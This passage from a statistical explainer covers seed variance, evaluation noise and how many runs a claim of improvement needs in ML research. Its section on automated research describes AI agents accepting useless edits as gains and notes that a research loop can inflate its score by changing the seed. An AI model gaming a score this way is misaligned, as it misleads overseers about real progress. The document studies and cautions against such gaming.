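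The seed check also gave weaker support to their explanation for the gain. They argue that the warm-up teaches a model to retrieve information from earlier in a text, but retrieval error fell with only two of the three seeds. Their evidence for the retrieval explanation comes mainly from comparisons across four data mixtures and three model sizes. The effect on grammar changed sign between seeds.

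The gap in grammar scores between two runs could also change widely during training. In a longer experiment with another dataset, the model with the warm-up was 3.0 points ahead after 21 billion tokens but 15.5 points behind after 100 billion. The score on one benchmark can therefore be very unstable even when the average over many benchmarks is stable.

### Similar accuracy, different answers after fine-tuning

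Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They measured how much accuracy varied and how often two runs gave the same answer. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Examples on which two runs disagreed |
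|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (spotting duplicate questions) | 92.0% | 0.07 points | 4.0% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 94.5% | 0.16 points | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 5.2% |
| WiC (whether a word keeps its meaning) | 68.4% | 2.8 points | 20.9% |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 73.2% | 12.8 points | 32.4% |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 69.6% | 18.2 points | 28.2% |

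On BoolQ, two runs typically had almost the same accuracy but disagreed on about 170 of the 3,270 validation questions, or one in twenty. This is what Jordan's account of independent errors would predict. If each run was equally likely to be right on those 170 questions and the errors were independent, a single run's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, close to the observed 0.24.

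The standard deviation of 18.2 points on RTE probably reflects failed runs. Two runs at 47%, the score for always giving the less common answer, and three at 84% would produce almost exactly the reported average and standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues also tested the model on RTE as part of an older collection of tasks, where it averaged 84.0%.

Zhou and colleagues highlight MRPC, a paraphrase task, as a case where accuracy is stable across runs but individual answers are not. They report an average accuracy of 90.3% but say that two runs were both correct on only 52.3% of examples. These figures are incompatible, because two runs that are each wrong on 9.7% of examples must both be correct on at least 80.6%. The BoolQ result is better evidence that runs with similar accuracy can disagree.

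### A large model that sometimes fails

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning can be unstable for larger models too. The paper describes fine-tuning models with 21 to 36 billion weights, about 4 billion of them active for each token, to reason in Greek. Three runs of one configuration, differing only in their seeds, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training recipe in the study.

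Two of the runs differed by only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the spread comes from the other run. It scored 35.6% on logic problems, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while those two scored 56.2% and 54.0%. If the benchmark's three parts count equally, the lower logic score accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two runs.

The weak run also left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a change in how the model answered more than weaker reasoning. Three runs are too few to show how often such failures happen.

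The seed had no visible effect on whether the study met its main goal. All three runs produced reasoning in Greek, whereas the original model had produced none in 1,000 responses. A single run is enough to detect a change that large, but not a change of a few points in accuracy.

### Evaluation noise in reasoning and agent benchmarks

When models write long answers, their scores can change a great deal between evaluations, even without retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, using seeds that affected only the random choice of words in the answers.

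Two of the benchmarks, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure seems too high, because the standard deviation on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points if errors are independent. The 15 may be the range of scores instead.

Even so, one evaluation is a poor basis for comparing two models. If a model solves 30% of 30 problems on average, its score could have a standard deviation of up to 8.4 points. Averaging ten evaluations reduces this to about 2.6 points and requires no retraining.

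Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-evaluated several 1.5-billion-weight models whose developers had used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The gains fell within the range of scores that the starting model produced without this training. That comparison alone is too strict, because averaging many evaluations can establish a gain smaller than the range of single scores. But in a standard setup, they found few or no statistically significant gains from reinforcement learning on models of this kind. It worked better on some other base models.

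They report that the computer cluster used for evaluation changed AIME'24 scores by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. The evidence that hardware caused these gaps is weak. If each cluster's score was an average of ten evaluations, as most of the paper's results are, scores from five identical clusters could easily differ by about 6 points by chance.

These experiments don't measure how much reinforcement learning varies from one training run to the next.

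The same limitation affects experiments on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. For *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on many sets of 10,000 examples. They ran each benchmark task three times and reported standard errors, usually between 1 and 2 points per benchmark. Because these errors come from repeating the evaluation, they don't include the variation that repeating the training would add.

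Their results may contain an accidental replication. Two of the comparisons seem to include the same recipe, with all 10,000 tasks from a source called SWE-Smith. It averaged 18.8% over three benchmarks in one comparison and 16.7% in the other. This 2.1-point gap shows how much two nearly identical experiments can differ, but it doesn't prove that training added any variation, because evaluation noise alone would give the difference a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

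A gap of that size matters for the improvements that Raoof and colleagues report. Their best method of filtering tasks beat random selection by 3.3 points on average, which is 2.7 standard errors if evaluation is the only source of noise. If each training run also added noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same gain would be only 1.8 standard errors. The method was also the best of four filtering methods, which makes a lucky result more likely.

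### What reduces the variation

More training data doesn't reliably make fine-tuning more stable. Among Zhou and colleagues' 13 tasks, those with larger training sets tended to have slightly smaller standard deviations, but the correlation of −0.25 is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few tasks.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tested the effect of data more directly. They fine-tuned a speech transcription model with 2 billion weights and measured how much its error rates differed between groups of speakers, such as ethnic groups or people with different accents. They compared the effect of the seed with that of audio compression, which determines how many tokens represent each second of speech.

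Seeds caused more variation than compression on 23 of 30 measures of inequality with 460 hours of training speech, but on only 6 with 960 hours. A larger effect from compression could explain that drop by itself. But on one measure of ethnic inequality, the number of seeds needed to detect a given difference fell from five to one, so seed variance must have shrunk there.

The amount of data may not be the reason, because the extra 500 hours also contained more varied speech. An experiment designed to separate variety from quantity was inconclusive. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean type of speech, the standard deviation between seeds rose by 37%. Training for three epochs instead of one also increased it, by 20% on their main measure.

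Larger test sets help when most of the variation comes from luck with particular test examples, as it seems to on BoolQ. They did not help in the speech experiment, where Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. This made the uncertainty from sampling recordings nine times smaller, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22, because the models really did differ in how unequally they performed across accents.

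Ordinary validation did not reveal these differences. The six seeds' word error rates (the share of words transcribed wrongly) differed by only 0.04 points on new recordings from the same source as the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on the same-source recordings had the highest on Common Voice. Jordan's image networks showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal accuracy on photographs like those in their training data and larger differences on drawings.

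Preventing failed runs probably reduces variation between seeds most on tasks where runs fail, as in the Greek experiment and probably on RTE. However, the speech results show that even when training looks stable on familiar data, the seed can still affect performance on other data.

The evidence that larger models vary less across seeds is weak. Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and three seeds, and the range on Common Voice fell from 8.57 to 2.66 points. Part of the fall comes from using fewer seeds. After adjusting for that, the larger model's standard deviation would be about half the smaller one's, but an estimate from three runs is very uncertain. The Greek models were much larger still, yet one of their runs lost more than 7 points.

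The 3-billion-parameter pretraining runs are the best evidence that larger models are stable, with average scores only 0.5 points apart. But they do not show that size was the cause, because they differed from the less stable experiments in several other ways. They started from random weights and used large batches, and their scores were averaged over ten benchmarks and six checkpoints.

### The largest models are rarely trained twice

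Very few researchers have repeated the pretraining of a large language model. Van der Wal and colleagues list earlier collections with 25 versions of BERT-base and ten runs of GPT-2, all with fewer than 400 million weights. The largest repeated experiment they mention is by Madaan and others, who pretrained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model with ten seeds on 210 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the intermediate checkpoints from that experiment are not public.

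The main obstacle to repeating training with different seeds is the compute required. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed about 1,136 GPU-hours to train their 3-billion-weight model on 21 billion tokens. Commercial models often train on tens of trillions. At the same speed, training even this fairly small model on 20 trillion tokens would take more than a million GPU-hours, and each additional seed would take as many again.

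Haupt and colleagues know of no public set of repeated runs at the scale of the leading models, and they do not predict whether the noise would grow or shrink with model size. Larger models may answer easy questions correctly whatever the seed, which would reduce the noise. But developers also test those models on harder questions, where the answers may again depend on the seed.

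## How many runs a claim of improvement needs

The number of runs a claim needs depends on how large the gain is relative to the standard deviation between runs. Suppose an old and a new method have the same standard deviation, σ, and the new method's true average accuracy is higher by δ. A researcher trains each method n times and compares the averages.

1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
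2. If the methods were equally good, the measured difference would be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time. Claiming a difference only beyond that threshold keeps the false-positive rate at 5%.
3. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gain would clear the threshold only half the time. To clear it 80% of the time (80% power), the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

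Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

To detect a gain of 1 point, each method needs about 4 runs if σ is 0.5 points, 16 if it is 1 point and 63 if it is 2 points. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

With Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 points on CIFAR-10, four runs per method are enough to confirm a gain of 0.3 points, but a gain of 0.1 points needs about 35. Reimers and Gurevych reran two name recognisers and got medians 0.17 points apart. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 25 runs of each.

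Reinforcement learning usually needs more runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds when training language models. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain nearly 100. Verma points out that the standard deviation must come from separate training runs. Fluctuations in one run's score during training, or the error from a small test set, can't replace it.

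### Why small samples need more

The formula is exact only if σ is known, but researchers usually have to estimate it from the same few runs. Colas and colleagues explain how Welch's t-test deals with this. It divides the difference between the averages by a standard error calculated from the two groups' own standard deviations, s₁ and s₂:

t = (difference between averages) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n).

A few runs can have similar scores by luck, which makes the standard error too small and t too large. The test therefore compares t with a distribution that is wider than the normal one, especially when there are few runs. With four runs per method, the threshold is about 2.45 instead of 1.96. Four runs then have only about a 65% chance of detecting a gain of two standard deviations, and an 80% chance requires five or six. At 16 or 63 runs per method, one more run is enough to compensate for the higher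 threshold.

The table gives the smallest true gain that the test would detect 80% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Runs per method | In standard deviations | If σ is 0.15 points | If σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.46 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.30 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.20 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.14 points | 4.5 points |

A pilot experiment can also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, σ. If the true value is 1.5 times the estimate, the study needs 2.25 times as many runs as planned.

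Testing many variants requires even more runs. If researchers divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, as Colas and colleagues suggest, ten comparisons need about 70% more runs per method than a single comparison.

Five seeds can easily miss a real difference. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) first compared its method with four competitors on one noisy task, using five seeds per method, and found no significant difference. With 15 seeds, its method differed significantly from all four (p < 0.002). The paper then resampled the original scores to estimate how often its test would detect a difference if a competitor's worst-case result were 1.5 times that of its own method. The estimates were 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. They are rough because they rest on only five scores per method, but the first result was clearly poor evidence that the methods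 were equal.

### A comparison with three seeds

In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their reinforcement learning method, VEP-RL, with an existing one, DAPO, for improving Qwen3.5-9B, a model that answers questions about images. They ran each method with three seeds and measured average accuracy over 14 benchmarks.

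| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64% | 87.88% | 3.24 points |
| 43 | 84.18% | 87.88% | 3.70 points |
| 44 | 84.79% | 87.29% | 2.50 points |

The three gains average 3.15 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the standard error is 0.61/√3, or 0.35. With only three pairs, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either way, from 1.64 to 4.65 points.

This is good evidence that VEP-RL beats DAPO on these benchmarks, but the size of the gain is uncertain. With the same spread, an average gain below 1.5 points would not have been significant.

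The evidence for the paper's smaller claims is weaker. Removing one component, which contrasts the image regions behind right and wrong answers, lowered the 14-benchmark average by about 0.7 points. Xiao and colleagues report runs with multiple seeds only for the main comparison. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 points, so a 0.7-point drop could easily be due to chance.

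Xiao and colleagues paired the runs by seed, which gave both methods the same data order. Pairing reduces noise if a seed that raises one method's score also raises the other's, because the shared effect cancels in the difference. It did not reduce noise in these runs. The scores had standard deviations of 0.32 points for DAPO and 0.34 for VEP-RL, so independent runs would give differences with a standard deviation of √(0.32² + 0.34²), or 0.47 points. The paired differences had a larger standard deviation, 0.61 points.

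Three pairs are too few to show that a lucky seed for one method tends to be unlucky for the other, and the excess is probably due to chance. Treating the six runs as independent would give a narrower interval, from 2.40 to 3.89 points. But researchers should choose the analysis before seeing the results, because picking the narrower interval afterwards overstates the precision.

### When sharing seeds helps

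Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general rule. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, the average of n paired differences has variance

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n.

The comparison is more precise if the two methods' scores are positively correlated and less precise if they are negatively correlated. If the methods have equal standard deviations and ρ is 0.9, the variance of the estimated difference between them falls to a tenth, the same reduction as from ten times as many independent runs.

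Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government learned its tax policy with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the basic income reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The 95% interval from the paired analysis was a reduction of 0.027 to 0.052. Ignoring the pairing widened the interval, which then ran from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018 and so could not establish that inequality fell.

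Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, and that the basic income only adjusts that regime. Neural network training often lacks this stability. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, a tiny change to one weight eventually produced a different network, and a new training method changes far more than that. In reinforcement learning, the two models being compared also soon generate different answers to learn from, even if they receive the questions in the same order.

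Pairing is more useful when the shared randomness still affects the final scores, as with a common data split or a common set of test questions. It should also help with the fairness scores that Ganesh and colleagues measured, which depended strongly on the data order regardless of the initial weights. Researchers can check whether pairing helps by running a pilot with enough seeds to estimate the correlation between paired scores.

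### What to vary between runs

Researchers disagree about which random choices should differ between runs. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomizing as many as possible. They studied five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 times, varying only that source.

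Resampling the data produced the most variance. Initialization generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order. Jordan's review credits the paper with finding a larger effect of data order, but the paper describes the two as on par. Automated searches for good hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, added about as much variance as initialization.

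Averaging reduces only the noise that differs between runs, which is a reason to randomize everything. Suppose the data split contributes a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the seeds contribute 0.2. With ten runs on one fixed split, the average has an error of √(0.3² + 0.2²/10), or 0.31 points, and more seeds would hardly reduce it. If each run also draws a new split, the error is √[(0.3² + 0.2²)/10], or 0.11 points. The difference matters less when both methods use the same split, because part of the split's effect on their scores cancels in the comparison.

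Ideally, researchers would also repeat the hyperparameter search for every run, but that takes a lot of compute. Bouthillier and colleagues report that randomizing more of the other sources of variation comes closer to the ideal result with 1/51 of the compute.

They also propose judging an improvement by how likely one run of the new method is to beat one run of the old, because with enough runs even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a 75% chance corresponds to an average gain of about 0.95 standard deviations. This standard guards against overselling tiny gains, but it would also reject a small, real improvement that takes no extra effort to adopt.

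Bethard (2022), in *We Need to Talk About Random Seeds*, warns that varying only the seed is a risky basis for comparing methods. Bouthillier and colleagues' measurements also indicate that a distribution over seeds leaves out important uncertainty. Bethard accepts searching over seeds as part of choosing a good model, but Jordan's results suggest that this helps little when training is stable.

Other developers prefer fixed seeds and deterministic software, which make bugs easier to find. But even when two deterministic runs share a seed, a change made to one of them can alter its score merely by sending training down a different path. Such a difference in score is repeatable, but it is no more informative than a difference between two random seeds.

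Testing on many tasks also improves precision, as in the stratified bootstrap analysis of the 56 Atari games. Agarwal and colleagues recommended that method and favoured the interquartile mean, which keeps a few extreme runs from dominating the result by averaging only the middle half of the scores. The resulting interval covers only the tasks tested and does not account for a fixed offset between two implementations, like those Hundal and colleagues found.

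### Choosing the best result

The sample-size formula applies when researchers decide in advance which runs to compare. Reporting the best seed violates this condition, as when Dodge and colleagues took the best of 625 runs.

*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that learns from its own errors to detect faked medical images. One configuration scored 87.0, the best in the study, but only 76.5 and 74.5 with two other seeds. Its average of 79.3 was no better than a system without the learning step. The paper instead recommends another configuration, which scored 86.5 and 81.5, and calls its 4.5-point average advantage genuine. Two runs that differ by 5 points are too few to establish this.

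A result can even change sign from one seed to another. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a method that trains a language model on its own most common answers. The first seed raised accuracy by 4.0 points, but the next two lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0, so the average effect was almost zero.

Uneven tuning has a similar effect. Suppose researchers compare two equally good methods, trying 50 settings for their own and five for the older one, and the choice of setting makes no difference to accuracy. If they report each method's best test score, the new method will lead by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, because it had more chances to get a lucky score. In practice some settings do matter, which usually increases the advantage of the method that was tuned more. Giving both methods the same search budget removes most of this bias.

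Choosing the version with the best validation score is especially misleading when the validation set is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions, on two text-classification tasks. The table compares the gain on the examples used to choose the instructions with the gain on 600 new examples.

| Task | Examples used to choose | Apparent gain | Gain on new examples |
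|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| TREC | 256 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |

With 16 examples, a 25-point gain is only four more correct answers, and GEPA had 114 candidate instructions to choose from on TREC and 80 on Banking77. The real gains with the small set were slightly larger than with a larger set, perhaps because testing each candidate on fewer examples left room for more candidates, so the small set did not clearly lead to worse instructions. But the reported gain was six to sixteen times too large.

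### False credit in automated research

Automated research repeats this selection many times. An AI agent edits a program, runs it and keeps the edit if the score improves. If the agent compares one run of the edited program with one fresh run of the original, a useless edit will score better half the time. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) tested an edit that only renamed a variable in a small language model's training code. A one-run check accepted it 8 times out of 20.

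Requiring a minimum gain lowers this rate but does not eliminate false improvements. In a simulation, Zanolini and Le averaged three runs of each program and required a gain of about one standard error. A useless change would still pass 16% of the time, so an agent that tried 100 useless changes would get credit for about 16 of them.

Some agents compare each new score with the best score so far instead of rerunning the current program. Later edits must then beat any earlier lucky score, so fewer useless ones pass. Of 100 useless edits, only about four would set a new record. But the final record would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the program's true average, and the agent would report that gap as progress.

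*PACE* (2026) measured how often language-model agents that modify themselves accept false improvements. Agents that accepted any change with a better score made 13 to 21 changes per run on average. In a second check, with random word choice switched off, 72% to 100% of these changes counted as false improvements. The smallest model's accuracy on new tasks fell by 4.9 points, while the largest model had no overall loss. Agents that required statistical evidence made fewer than one change per run. This prevented the false changes, but a rule that accepts almost nothing might also miss real improvements.

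*AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a gain larger than two standard deviations of a single run and requires a second seed to confirm a smaller one. The difference between two runs varies more than a single run does, so a change with no real effect would exceed that threshold about 8% of the time, assuming the current program's score comes from one run that wasn't selected for being high. If confirmation only means beating the same score again, about a third of such changes would be accepted overall. Rerunning the current program as well would make the second check stricter.

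A permissive rule for accepting changes does little harm if it only guides the search. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses a rule that a useless change passes about 28% of the time, but bases its claims on a separate set of tasks. This caution was justified, because the outcome on 20 of 51 tasks changed across three identical evaluations, even though the totals completed were 30, 30 and 31. The paper calculates that one attempt at each of 33 tasks could reliably detect only a gain of about 25 points or more, and three attempts at each a gain of 14 or more.

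When the tasks stay the same, new seeds can serve as the final test. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures seed noise before it counts any change as an improvement. It then reruns its best result with new seeds and reports the average of those runs instead of the original score. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) does the same with two seeds that its agent did not use during the search.

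An AI research agent must not control the random seeds. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that a research loop judged by a single score can raise that score by changing the seed, without improving the method.

### When only one run is affordable

One run of each method gives no estimate of σ, so a researcher with enough compute for only one run of a new method needs to estimate σ from other runs. Repeating the older method often takes the least compute. With n₁ runs of one method and n₂ of the other, the standard error of the difference between their means is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If σ is known, comparing one run of each method can detect a gain of about 4.0σ with 80% power. Comparing one new run with a large set of baseline runs can detect a gain of 2.8σ with the same power.

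*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) used a version of this design to test many changes to language models. Three baseline seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.002 on a combined benchmark score. The paper flagged a single run as different if its score was more than two standard deviations from the baseline average.

Three runs are too few for that threshold. In general, a modification with no effect would cross it about 22% of the time, because both the baseline average and σ are uncertain. The paper's own error rate is probably much lower, because it also ran three seeds of two modified models and used the largest of the three standard deviations. Both modifications remained significantly better than the baseline in the three-seed comparison.

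A community benchmark can measure the noise once for everyone. In one contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, entries must bring the average loss, L, below 3.28. As *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) explains, the required margin depends on the number of seeds, n:

(3.28 − L) × √n ≥ 0.004.

A single run must reach 3.276, but an average of four runs only needs to reach 3.278. The standard deviation between seeds is about 0.0013, so either result is about three standard errors below the target. An entry whose true average only just matches the target would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

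A steadier measure can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning agents, one with a memory and one without. Detecting a 5-point gap in their success rates would take 43 seeds, or 36 if every trained agent were evaluated three times. Averaging performance over the whole of training would reduce the number to nine, but that average also rewards fast learning, so it measures something slightly different from the final score. With a pass-or-fail verdict on whether each agent had learned the task, detecting a 5-point gap would take 369 seeds.

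For coding agents, *SERA* (2026) recommends using at least three seeds and being sceptical of gains below 2 to 3%, which is about the size of most gains reported in that field. It also suggests testing a method at several scales to check whether the results follow a smooth trend. If they do, several smaller runs can support the result of one large run, provided that the method behaves similarly at the larger scale.

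One seed is enough for some measurements. Verma reports a single-seed result for a technique that speeds up text generation by guessing several tokens at once. The number of correct guesses varied little between prompts and between settings, so one model gave a reliable average. Measuring a gain in accuracy from training needs more than one seed, because further tests of one trained model can't show how another run would have turned out. Verma had to retract an earlier claim, based on one seed, that storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format did not reduce its quality.
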